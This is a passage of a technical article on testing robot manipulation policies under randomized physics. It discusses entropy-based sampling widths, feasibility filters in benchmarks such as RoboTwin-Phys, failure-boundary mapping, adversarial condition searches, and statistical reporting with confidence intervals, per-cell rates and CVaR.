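Both methods measure width by entropy, and the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the units. A uniform mass range from 0.1 to 2 kg has an entropy of $\log 1.9 = 0.64$ in kilograms and $\log 1900 = 7.55$ in grams. Changing units adds the same constant to the entropy of every distribution, so it doesn't affect which one is widest. But entropy figures from different studies can't be compared without the units.

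Taking the logarithm of a parameter has a larger effect, because it can change which distribution has the highest entropy. For a new coordinate $y=g(x)$,

$$\mathcal{H}(y)=\mathcal{H}(x)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log|g'(x)|\right],$$

and the last term depends on the distribution. The table compares two ways to draw masses from 0.1 to 2 kg.

| Distribution of mass | Entropy of mass in kg | Entropy of log mass |
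|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Log-uniform | 0.29 | 1.10 |

Maximizing entropy gives uniform sampling if the program stores the mass in kilograms and log-uniform sampling if it stores the logarithm, so the result depends on which coordinate the researcher chose.

Akkaya and colleagues wrote many parameters as exponentials. The size of the cube was its default size times $e^{0.15\lambda}$, and its sliding friction was the default times $e^{\lambda}$. At an entropy of 0.39 per parameter, the typical range of $\lambda$ is about 1.5 wide. The highest friction is then 4.4 times the lowest, but the largest size is only 1.25 times the smallest. The two ranges contribute equally to the entropy because of the factor 0.15, which the team chose. We can still compare the small, large and XXL ranges with each other, since they all use the same coordinates.

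### Coverage of a box that someone chose

GoFlow, the method in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025), learns the shape of the distribution as well as its width. It trains the policy $\pi$ and the sampling distribution $p$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(p)-\beta\,D_{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p).$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second favours spread-out distributions. The third penalizes sudden changes from the previous distribution, because such changes can destabilize training. Here $\alpha$ is a weight, not a required success rate.

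The distribution itself is a normalizing flow, a neural network $f$ that turns simple random numbers $z$ into parameter values $x$ through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the program can calculate the probability density of every world it draws:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

A flow can leave out the gripper's failing corner, for example, by drawing heavy objects only when friction is high.

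The paper compares methods by coverage, the share of uniformly drawn worlds that a policy handles. Five of the six simulated tasks involve balancing, flying or walking. In the sixth, a robot arm puts a gear on a shaft without vision or exact information about how the gear sits in its gripper. The last row gives the results on a real arm.

| Task | No randomization | Fixed wide range | LSDR | ADR | DORAEMON | GoFlow |
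|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| Ant | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Quadcopter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Quadruped | 8.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 27.5% |
| Humanoid | 0.1% | 19.5% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Gear insertion, simulated | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Gear insertion, real | 3/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 | 9/10 |

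GoFlow has the highest coverage on every task, but the percentages are low because the outer limits are very wide. The quadruped's body mass runs from 0 to 200 kg and the quadcopter's from 0.01 to 20 kg. The limits are deliberately wide, to show how the methods perform when most worlds are too hard.

The choice of outer range also affects how the methods rank. ADR and DORAEMON normally begin in the middle of the outer range and grow outward, so they cannot expand if no policy can solve the task there. On the cart and pole, the ant and the humanoid, DORAEMON covered less than training on a fixed wide range did. It covered more on box pushing, where the starting point had been moved to easy values. Each paper reports that its own method did best, on outer ranges chosen for that paper.

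On the real arm, GoFlow succeeded in 9 out of 10 attempts, clearly beating the 3 out of 10 without randomization. Its lead over the fixed wide range, which succeeded in 6 out of 10, is weaker evidence that it is better. If the two were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about 15% of the time.

The same policies that inserted 9 out of 10 real gears covered only 3.5% of the simulated worlds, and the outer limits explain most of the difference. In simulation, the gear could be up to 5 cm off in each of two directions and turned by up to 22.5°. In the real test, the researchers shifted the gripper by at most 1 cm, in one direction only. Turning hardly matters for this task, so a policy that worked whenever both offsets were under 1 cm would cover

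$$\frac{2}{10}\times\frac{2}{10}=4\%$$

of the simulated box. The same policy would score 100% if the outer limits were 1 cm and 1% if they were 10 cm.

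## What do benchmarks with varied physics measure?

Many benchmarks for robot manipulation vary how a scene looks and where its objects are placed, but leave mass and friction at their default values. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and its "strong domain randomization" changes the clutter on the table, the background textures, the lighting, the table height and the wording of the instruction. The five difficulty levels of *LIBERO-X* (2026) change positions, layouts, objects, colours, textures and wording. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also changes the camera position and the robot's starting position. None of the three varies mass or friction, so a policy can do well on all of them and still drop objects that are heavier or more slippery than usual.

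*The Colosseum* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) samples friction from 0.75 to 1.0 and mass from a range that depends on the task. Across this friction range, the force a two-finger grip needs changes by at most a third. Only two of the five models tested could do the tasks in which mass or friction varied, so the results for the other three were inconclusive.

### Thirteen attributes at once

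In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues added physics to the 50 tasks of *RoboTwin 2.0* to create *RoboTwin-Phys*. It draws values for 13 attributes independently in each episode.

| What changes | Range |
|---|---|
| Object | mass 0.125–4 × nominal; size 0.85–1.05 × nominal; centre of mass moved by up to 1.5 cm along each axis; damping of doors, drawers and switches 0–25 |
| Contact | friction 0.01–1.25; restitution (bounciness) 0–0.5 |
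| Robot | damping of the arm and gripper joints 0.5–3 × nominal |
| Table | lowered by up to 8 cm; tilted by up to 2° |
| Camera | moved by up to 10 cm while facing the same point, shifted by up to 3 cm, or rotated by up to 10° |
| Outside force | a sideways push of up to a tenth of the object's weight |

The ranges of mass and friction are very wide. At a friction coefficient of 0.01, each of two fingers must press with 50 times the object's weight to hold it. If the object's own coefficient sets the friction at the contact, the largest grip force needed is 4,000 times the smallest, compared with 18 times in the grasping task of Liu and colleagues. The shape of the distribution is not stated, and it affects how often low friction is drawn. Uniform sampling would put 7% of the draws below a coefficient of 0.1, compared with 48% for log-uniform sampling.

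Zhang and colleagues tested five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Fast-WAM, Motus and FACT are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. π0.5 and Galaxea-VLA are vision-language-action models. Each model ran 100 episodes per task, or 5,000 in total.

| Model | No randomization | Looks and layout randomized | Physics randomized as well | Loss from adding physics |
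|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.9% | 91.8% | 44.2% | 47.5 points |
| Motus | 88.7% | 87.0% | 39.6% | 47.4 points |
| FACT | 88.4% | 86.6% | 39.1% | 47.5 points |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 76.8% | 31.6% | 45.2 points |
| Galaxea-VLA | 93.7% | 92.8% | 37.8% | 55.0 points |

All five models lose at least 45 points, and Galaxea-VLA drops from first place to fourth. With 5,000 episodes per model, chance can't explain losses this large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks largely miss a separate kind of robustness. How well the results support this conclusion depends on which sampled worlds they kept for the test and what else changed in those worlds.

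### Worlds that the expert cannot solve

Before testing, the benchmark discards any sampled world in which an expert planner, a program that generates successful demonstrations, fails the task. This is called a feasibility filter. The original benchmark also has one. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes keeping only the starting states that pass the "official validity check".

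Zhang and colleagues want each failure to reflect the policy's weakness rather than a world in which the task has no solution. Unsolvable worlds are a problem with wide ranges. On the extreme range in the gripper example, the best possible policy scored only 9.7%, and a filter would have removed such worlds.

However, the filter changes the distribution that the benchmark tests. Let $e(\xi)$ be 1 if the expert succeeds in world $\xi$ and 0 if it fails. The success-rate integral then becomes

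$$\text{filtered success rate}=\frac{\int s(\xi)\,e(\xi)\,p(\xi)\,d\xi}{\int e(\xi)\,p(\xi)\,d\xi}.$$

The score now partly depends on the expert's abilities. Suppose the expert is a gripper that presses with 20 N, and the tester samples from the slippery range, with friction from 0.1 to 1.2 and mass from 0.1 to 2 kg. The expert fails in 14.9% of the worlds, and the filter removes those worlds.

| Policy | All sampled worlds | Worlds the 20 N expert can solve |
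|---|---|---|
| 15 N | 77.5% | 91.1% |
| 20 N | 85.1% | 100% |
| 30 N | 92.5% | 100% |

The 30 N policy is better than the 20 N policy, but the filtered test can't show this because it removes the worlds where the extra force matters. The sampled conditions also differ from the published limits. Friction is below 0.2 in 9% of the worlds before filtering but only 3% afterwards, and none of those 3% contains an object heavier than 0.82 kg.

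The same can happen with any expert that isn't optimal. For the original benchmark, Chen and colleagues had a language model write the expert programs and revise them after failed simulations, without randomizing mass or friction. Such a program might drop a slippery bottle that a policy could keep hold of by adjusting its grip. If so, the benchmark treats a solvable world as impossible, and the policy gets no credit for succeeding there.

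The rejection rate would show how much this matters, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it. If the filter rejects a share $r$ of the draws for every task and a model scores $S$ on the rest, its success rate over the stated distribution lies between

$$(1-r)S \quad\text{and}\quad (1-r)S+r.$$

The lower value applies if the model fails in every rejected world, and the upper value if it succeeds in all of them. For Fast-WAM, a rejection rate of 20% would give a range from 35% to 55%, and a rate of 50% would give 22% to 72%. Since the filter targets difficult worlds, the true value is probably nearer the lower end.

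The filter may also keep some worlds in which the task is impossible. Zhang and colleagues describe the sideways push as active "during the policy stage". If the expert's check runs without the push, the policy may face a harder world than the expert did. A push of a tenth of an object's weight can slide it across the table when the friction coefficient is below 0.1.

The training data have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues released more than 5,000 expert demonstrations with the physical values of each episode, but kept only the successful ones. A policy trained to imitate them therefore gets no examples from the edges of the ranges where the expert fails.

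### Narrower limits for nine tasks

Nine of the 50 tasks have their own limits, which are often much narrower.

| Task | Limits for most tasks | Limits for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying a bin; putting bread in a skillet | centre of mass moved by up to 15 mm | 1 mm |
| Hammering a block; lifting a roller; throwing away bottles; scanning an object | centre of mass moved by up to 15 mm | 2 mm |
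| Opening a microwave | joint damping 0–25 | 0–0.25 |
| Turning a switch | joint damping 0–25 | 0–1 |
| Putting an object in a cabinet | size 0.85–1.05; arm and gripper damping 0.5–3 | both fixed at nominal |

The skillet and scanning tasks also have smaller camera movements, and the skillet task has tighter limits on object size and table tilt.

The narrower limit makes physical sense for the slender hammer. It's less clear why the microwave needs one, since a microwave could plausibly have a door too stiff for the robot to open. Zhang and colleagues say they set the nine ranges by "empirical calibration" of the sensitive parameters, but they don't describe the procedure. If they narrowed a range because the expert kept failing, the new limits reflect the expert's abilities as much as the variety of real microwaves.

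Narrowing can't have changed the averages much. If Fast-WAM had failed every episode of the nine tasks, it would have scored 38.6% overall instead of 44.2%. For the other models, the difference would be at most about 7 points.

The effect on individual tasks could be larger. Zhang and colleagues list roller lifting among the more robust tasks, with success rates from 65% to 91%. But the roller's centre of mass moves by at most 2 mm, so the result doesn't show that the models can lift an unbalanced roller. Hammering is difficult even with the narrower limit, with success rates from 8% to 17%.

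### What besides mass and friction changed

Mass and friction alone may not explain the drop of 45 to 55 points. The 13 attributes include the camera position and the table height, and changes in either can make a policy reach for the wrong place. According to *ExStereo* (2026), the original benchmark's default randomization varies the table height by up to 3 cm in either direction and keeps the head camera fixed. The settings in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) move that camera by at most 1 cm. In *RoboTwin-Phys*, the camera can move by 10 cm, and uniform sampling would lower the table by more than 3 cm in five out of eight draws.

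Models' performance can fall as much without any change in mass or friction. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that performance fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the layout, viewpoint, starting position and other visual or language conditions. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) tested 15 changes one at a time on three models and ten tasks, and ranked them by how much they affected the robot's progress through each task. Changing the object's position and orientation ranked second, its size and shape sixth, the camera view eighth and the object's mass eleventh. They don't state the range of masses, and a wider range could have ranked mass higher.

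The per-task scores in *RoboTwin-Phys* also suggest that aiming is part of the problem. In three tasks, the robot has to press a bell, an alarm clock or a stapler rather than pick it up. An object's weight and the robot's grip on it should matter less in these tasks, though a slippery bell can slide away. The five models still average only 49% on them, compared with 38% over all 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues give no per-task scores with nominal physics, so these three tasks may be difficult even without varied physics. But that would be surprising for models that average 77% to 93% when only appearance and layout vary.

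Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues ran only the test with varied physics and took the other two columns of scores from published evaluations. Those scores depend heavily on how the policy was trained. *PerturBot* (2026) lists two published results for π0.5 on scenes with randomized appearance and layout, 76.8% after training on clean and randomized demonstrations and 46.0% after training on clean ones alone. The first matches the baseline that Zhang and colleagues use, but they don't describe how the copy of π0.5 they tested was trained. If it was trained only on clean scenes, the right baseline would be 46.0%, and the loss from adding varied physics would be 14 points instead of 45.

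Training also makes the visual changes look milder than the physical ones. When appearance and layout are randomized, π0.5 loses 6 points if it was trained on such scenes and 25 points (from 70.7% to 46.0%) if it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues mention no training of the five models on the new physical conditions, so the physical test is probably out-of-distribution for them. Its result therefore can't show that physical changes are inherently harder than visual ones.

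Running the same copy of each model on the same starting scenes, with and without varied physics, would remove the problem with the baselines. The benchmark lets testers vary physics without randomizing appearance and layout, but Zhang and colleagues report only the combined test. Even a physics-only test would need a breakdown by parameter, because the 13 attributes include the camera and the table. The episode seed makes every random draw reproducible, so anyone with the per-episode results could calculate success by friction, mass or camera movement.

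### Two benchmarks that test changes separately

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) test changes one at a time and then all together on 28 tasks for one or two robot arms. Unlike the 2024 original, their benchmark doesn't vary mass or friction. The closest changes are to the sizes and starting positions of the object the robot handles and the object that receives it, such as a rack. The article doesn't give the size limits. Morgan and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each combination of task and change, and trained both of their models on demonstrations without changes.

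Random starting positions lowered both models' performance, while changing the size of the handled object had no effect or helped, because larger objects are often easier to handle. A larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. A range of sizes can therefore raise the average success rate if it includes many large objects. Uniform sampling from the size range in *RoboTwin-Phys*, 0.85 to 1.05, would instead make three quarters of the objects smaller than nominal.

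Size had the opposite effect in *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models on 18 scenarios and varied 33 attributes one at a time, over 268 values in total. Of the six attributes analysed in detail, object size is the only physical property of an object. Both models did well at 0.8 and 0.9 times the normal size, but at 1.2 times they kept on average 68% of their normal performance. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger objects may be harder to perceive and grasp.

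These benchmarks discard infeasible values before testing. A value is feasible if the task starts correctly, the simulation stays stable and the robot can still do the task. But two values that are feasible separately may not be feasible together, so each sampled world must also be checked.

The final test in *VLA-GAUGE* applies three fixed combinations of changes to 270 scenarios and 12 models. One combines object size with noise in the robot's actions, a shifted image and a change in the camera's vertical position. Xiao and colleagues chose the combinations that most hurt both of the models used in the earlier tests, after excluding any that reduced both to zero. On average, the 12 models kept 9.3% of their normal performance, compared with 38% to 48% for the five models in *RoboTwin-Phys*. This difference doesn't show which benchmark has the harder range, because *RoboTwin-Phys* draws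 its changes at random within fixed limits instead of using the most damaging ones.

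## How can failures near the edges be found and reported?

Random sampling rarely reaches the corners of a range, so testers can run extra episodes near the failure boundary or use a program to search for conditions that make the policy fail. Both methods test difficult conditions more often than a robot would meet them, so the average result is a poor estimate of how well the policy would perform in use. Testers need to report results separately for different parts of the range.

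### Mapping a boundary with 20,000 episodes

*ROBOGATE* is a March 2026 study by Azuki Kim of AgentAI, which develops software for testing robots before deployment. It looks for the failure boundary of a simulated Franka arm. The arm has 15 seconds to pick up an object with a two-finger gripper and place it within 3 cm of a target. A scripted controller, a hand-written program that doesn't learn, moves the arm.

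Kim varied eight parameters: friction from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 0.05 to 2 kg, object size from 2 to 12 cm, the centre of mass, the error in the arm's joint positions, the number of obstacles, the object's shape and its placement. For the first 10,000 episodes, Kim used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each continuous parameter into as many slices as there are episodes and draws one value from each slice. This covers each range evenly, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular combination of extreme values is tested.

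The paper calls these draws uniform, although friction and mass are uniform only on a logarithmic scale. Kim found that success crosses 50% at a friction of 0.49. As a result of the logarithmic sampling, about 72% of the episodes had a friction below that value, compared with 38% under ordinary uniform sampling. The controller succeeded in 33.3% of the episodes, and ordinary uniform sampling would probably have given a much higher rate.

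Kim then ran another 10,000 episodes where success turns into failure:

1. The program divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins of equal width and computes the success rate in each bin.
2. It keeps the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70%.
3. The lowest and highest values in those bins become the new limits.
4. The program draws new episodes from this smaller range, 30% of them with friction below 0.3 and a mass of at least 0.5 kg.

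The success rate in these episodes was 63.9%. The robot and task were the same, so the increase comes from the new sampling. Kim also reports 48.6% for both sets together, but this averages equal numbers of episodes from two distributions and doesn't estimate success under either.

Each bin's success rate averages over all the other parameters, as do the tests that ADR runs at each limit. A friction bin with 50% success may contain light objects that the arm always lifts and heavy ones that it always drops, with few worlds near the boundary. Only 31.1% of the new episodes fell in the transition zone, although Kim expected about 40% from uniform sampling of the narrowed ranges.

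A scripted controller also scored 100% on a separate suite of 68 scenarios, which Kim used to compare it with learned models. The suite has 20 ordinary scenarios, 15 edge cases, 10 adversarial scenarios and 23 with randomized conditions. Another passage gives the scripted controller's score on the same 68 scenarios as 94%. The paper's abstract implies a single scripted controller throughout, but Kim never explicitly states that the program that scored 33.3% is the one that scored 100%. If it is, the suite must be far easier than the sampled range, because a controller that succeeds a third of the time would almost certainly fail at least one of 68 random worlds.

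### The fitted failure boundary

Kim summarized the 20,000 Franka episodes with a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A regression on friction $\mu$, mass $m$ and their product has the form

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{fail})}{1-P(\text{fail})}=a+b\,m-c\,\mu+d\,\mu m .$$

Failure and success are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero. Solving for friction gives the failure boundary, and Kim's version is

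$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419\,m}{3.691-1.400\,m}.$$

At a given mass, the model predicts mostly failures below this friction and mostly successes above it.

| Object mass | 0.1 kg | 0.5 kg | 1 kg | 1.4 kg | 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction at the boundary | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.19 | 2.59 |

The paper's text gives a friction threshold of 0.62 for a 1 kg object, but the printed equation gives 0.82. At a friction of 0.7, the controller would therefore be more likely to succeed than fail with that object according to the text, but more likely to fail according to the equation. The equation also predicts that the controller mostly fails above about 1.4 kg, even at the highest friction tested.

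Failures with light objects must often have causes other than weak grip, because the friction threshold in Kim's equation only doubles between 0.1 and 1 kg. If weak grip were the only cause, an object ten times as heavy would need ten times the friction, as it did for the gripper that squeezes with 20 N. The Franka's failures are 38% timeouts, 27% dropped objects, 20% collisions and 15% missed grasps. Timeouts are the most common failure over most of the friction range below 0.77, and collisions are the most common above 0.77. Kim suggests that a slippery object makes the gripper try again until time runs out, while a firm grip leaves more chances to hit an obstacle.

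The risk model that Kim trained on the same episodes has limited accuracy. Its AUC is 0.78, which means it gives a randomly chosen failed episode a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim estimates that even a perfect model would reach an AUC of only 0.85 to 0.90, because identical physical parameters don't always produce the same result.

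Kim takes the rise in AUC from 0.754 to 0.780 as evidence that the extra episodes near the boundary helped. But the second figure comes from twice as much data, so the improvement could come from having more episodes. The paper's other figures do not rule this out, because it gives the same 0.754 for the first 10,000 episodes and for a uniform design with 20,000, and its figure for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate.

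The paper's deployment advice also shows why separate limits on friction and mass are risky. Kim recommends using the Franka only with a friction above 0.49 and a mass below 0.94 kg. A 0.9 kg object with a friction of 0.5 meets both conditions, but the equation gives a friction boundary of 0.76 for that mass. A boundary drawn at 50% success is also too lenient for deployment, since Kim's acceptance test requires at least 92%.

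### Searching for conditions that cause failure

A search uses the results of earlier episodes to choose conditions that are more likely to make the policy fail, instead of trying to cover the range.

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches inside the same parameter space. It tested four vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, while changing an object's orientation, the lighting or the position of a printed image on the table. It didn't vary mass or friction. In each round, the search draws ten candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the conditions, runs the model on each one, and shifts the distribution towards the candidates that hurt performance most. After 50 rounds, the distribution should be concentrated on conditions where the model performs badly.

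The table shows average failure rates for object orientation, where the search had the largest effect.

| Model | Normal conditions | Uniform random orientations | Orientations found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% | 83% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% | 68% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% | 86% |

The ranking of the models also changes, with π0.5 failing least often on random orientations and OpenVLA-OFT failing least often on orientations found by search. π0.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who expects objects in every orientation equally often, but someone worried about a few especially bad orientations might prefer OpenVLA-OFT.

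The bad conditions also take up a limited part of the space. In one group of tasks, π0.5 failed in 98% of episodes drawn from the distribution that the search found. When Liu and colleagues made that distribution ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as with uniform draws. Orientations with a 98% failure rate can therefore make up at most about 18% of the space, since otherwise uniform draws would fail more often.

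Object shape is harder to search, because a shape has thousands of coordinates and most random changes to them produce nonsense. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by moving a few points on the surface and smoothly deforming the rest of the object to follow.

1. A vision-language model or a person picks the points to move. Other points stay fixed.
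2. The program draws many random sets of displacements and calculates the deformed shape for each.
3. The unchanged policy tries the task with each shape in a simulator, from random starting positions.
4. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success, changes some of their points again and repeats the test.

On 22 household objects, the search found shapes that reduced a grasping program's success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original objects. Random shape changes reduced it by 65%, so changing the shape at all accounts for much of the drop. When the team allowed only small average displacements, the search still reduced success by 58%.

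Goel and colleagues also printed some of the shapes in plastic. A real robot arm plugged in the original connector in 90% of attempts. With two of the deformed connectors, it succeeded in 22.5% and 55% of attempts (40 attempts each), so these failures were not just errors in the simulator.

### What a found failure shows

Finding one world where the policy fails is enough to disprove a claim that it works throughout the range. It doesn't show how often the policy will fail in use, because that depends on how common such worlds are, which a search for failures ignores by design. π0.5's 86% failure rate applies only to the orientations that the search selected. Likewise, the results with printed connectors don't show how many connectors in a factory have those shapes.

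A failure does not always reveal a weakness in the policy, because the task may be impossible in that world. Feasibility filters are meant to solve this problem, and retraining can also settle the question. After Goel and colleagues trained a connector policy on one of its worst shapes, its simulated success on that shape rose from 25% to 87.8%, so the task was possible with that shape. Success on the original connector fell from 96% to 87.5%. Liu, Ruan and colleagues retrained π0.5 on the conditions from their search, and its failure rate on the worst orientations fell from 86% to 57%. The remaining failures could be due to the policy or to orientations that make the task impossible.

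A search can also make failures look worse than they are, because it keeps the worst of many noisy measurements. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time in every world, and a search tests 500 worlds with 10 episodes each. There is a 96% chance that the policy will succeed four times or fewer in at least one of them. A tester should therefore run new episodes in the worst worlds and report the success rate from those. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the policy is safe, since a longer search or a different starting point might have found some.

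### Success per cell

Testers who want to know how often a policy fails, and where, can divide the range into cells and report a success rate for each. One cell might contain objects of 1 to 1.5 kg with a friction between 0.1 and 0.2. Each cell contains only some of the episodes, so its rate needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For $k$ successes in $n$ episodes, with $\hat p=k/n$, its ends are

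$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists the intervals for ten trials. The table compares some of them with the intervals for 100.

| Measured success | 95% interval, 10 episodes | 95% interval, 100 episodes |
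|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24–76% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 60–98% | 83–94% |
| 100% | 72–100% | 96–100% |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses 10 episodes per task and therefore treats its results for single tasks as coarse indicators. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about one task or for differences of less than 10 points between policies. Tests on real robots usually use far fewer. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found 39 with a stated number of real trials per cell. The most common number was 10 and the median was 15. Abuelsamen points out that even with 20 trials per cell, a gap of 20 points between two methods isn't statistically significant.

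Simulated episodes are easier to run, but the number of cells grows quickly. Ten friction bins and ten mass bins make 100 cells, and running 100 episodes in each takes 10,000 episodes, which would use up the whole first stage of *ROBOGATE*. Adding ten size bins raises the total to 100,000. A tester can save episodes by binning only the parameters that matter most and sampling the others at random, or by binning a single quantity that predicts failure. For a two-finger grip, bins based on the ratio of mass to friction would follow the failure boundary more closely than a grid.

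Sequential tests also save episodes when comparing two policies. The tester can check the results during the test and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without increasing the risk of a false conclusion. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this, because a tester who stops when the results look good will tend to stop when chance has inflated them. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that needed up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods. *Beyond Binary Success* extends sequential testing to scores other than success or failure, such as partial completion of a task.

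A cell's failures can also have different causes. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, argue that counting outcomes hides the structure of failures, and their benchmark for two-armed robots records how far each attempt got. In Kim's data, the kinds of failure at a friction of 0.3 differ from those at 1.0. A better grip could reduce slipping but would do little to prevent collisions.

### When there are no failures

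A cell without failures can still have a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three. After 10 successes in 10 episodes, the failure rate could still be nearly 30%, and after 300 successes it could be 1%.

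By this rule, a perfect score on Kim's 68 scenarios is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4% on scenarios of the same kind. In *FIRMGrasp*, all 51 simulated grasps held at a friction of 0.7, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each of 100 cells, a tester would need 300 episodes per cell, or 30,000 in total, without a failure.

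Across a range, the rule limits only the average failure rate, so a policy could succeed 300 times and still always fail in a small corner of that range. The rule also assumes that the episodes are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous operation. In simulation, 300 runs of one world with the same random seed may amount to a single trial. *Physical AI* also notes that confidence intervals don't establish robustness to a change of distribution, so even a perfect result is weak evidence about objects outside the tested range.

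### Changing the prior after the test

Reweighting a test to another prior doesn't always require a log of every episode. With success rates per cell, readers can multiply each rate $s_i$ by the share $w_i$ of objects that they expect in that cell, and add the results:

$$\text{success rate}=\sum_i w_i s_i .$$

Suppose a tester divides friction into four bins, from most to least slippery, and measures success rates of 10%, 50%, 90% and 95%. The overall success rate depends on how often the robot's users will encounter each level of friction.

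| | Bin 1 (most slippery) | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 (least slippery) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the bin | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 61% |
| Warehouse with dry cartons | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 81.5% |
| Kitchen with wet dishes | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 42% |

For the kitchen, the calculation is $0.4\times10+0.4\times50+0.15\times90+0.05\times95=42.25\%$. Each row uses the same policy and the same test, so no new episodes are needed. A reader who sees only the 61% can't work out the other two figures.

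Running the same number of episodes in each bin makes the results useful to more readers. With 100 episodes per bin, the kitchen's success rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the tester had divided the same 400 episodes according to the warehouse's shares, only 20 would have been in the most slippery bin, and the kitchen's margin would be about 7 points.

Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* to decide whether a robot should carry out a planned movement. In their simulated example, one arm picks up a box of uncertain mass and friction and hands it to another arm. The program simulates the plan once with its best guesses, a mass of 0.25 kg and friction of 0.5. It then finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or the motors are closest to their limits, and recalculates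 only those moments for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. It gives each combination a risk score, weights the score by the combination's probability, and adds up the results. If the total is too high, the real robot can first probe the box to learn more about it, which changes the probabilities. If the best guess has hardly moved, the program can recalculate the total without simulating the whole plan again.

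Reweighting works only if success within each cell stays the same for the new mix of objects. If the kitchen's dishes are all at the slippery end of the first bin, the policy may succeed less than 10% of the time. Friction bins also ignore any link between friction and mass, so if the kitchen's slippery objects are also heavy, the tester needs cells for both parameters.

### The worst cell and the worst fraction

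When nobody knows which objects a robot will handle, a tester can report the success rate in the worst cell. This rate doesn't depend on the share of objects in each cell, but it does depend on the size of the cells. If a tester divides the slippery range into two friction bins and two mass bins, the 20 N gripper's worst cell has a success rate of 50%. With four bins of each, the rate is practically zero. Reports with different grids therefore can't be compared by their worst cells. If the worst cell has few episodes, its success rate may also be low by chance.

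A compromise between the average and the worst case is to average over a fixed share of the worst conditions, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). At 25%, CVaR is the average success rate over the worst quarter of conditions. At 100%, it is the ordinary average, and at very small fractions it approaches the worst case. *RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, argues that CVaR is preferable because a single extreme or noisy sample can determine the worst case and make the robot brake or take long detours unnecessarily, while a plain average can hide a rare danger.

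In the four-bin example with equal shares, the CVaR at 25% is 10%, and at 50% it is the average of 10% and 50%, or 30%. For the warehouse, the worst quarter of objects consists of the first bin (5%), the second (15%) and a tenth of the third (5%), which gives

$$\frac{5\times10+15\times50+5\times90}{25}=50\%.$$

The kitchen's CVaR at 25% is 10%, because two fifths of its objects are in the worst bin. CVaR therefore still depends on the prior, but it also shows how far the result could fall if the prior is wrong. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CVaR as an average under a worst-case change to the distribution. For a fraction $\alpha$,

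$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{q}\sum_i q_i s_i\quad\text{where}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{w_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i q_i=1 .$$

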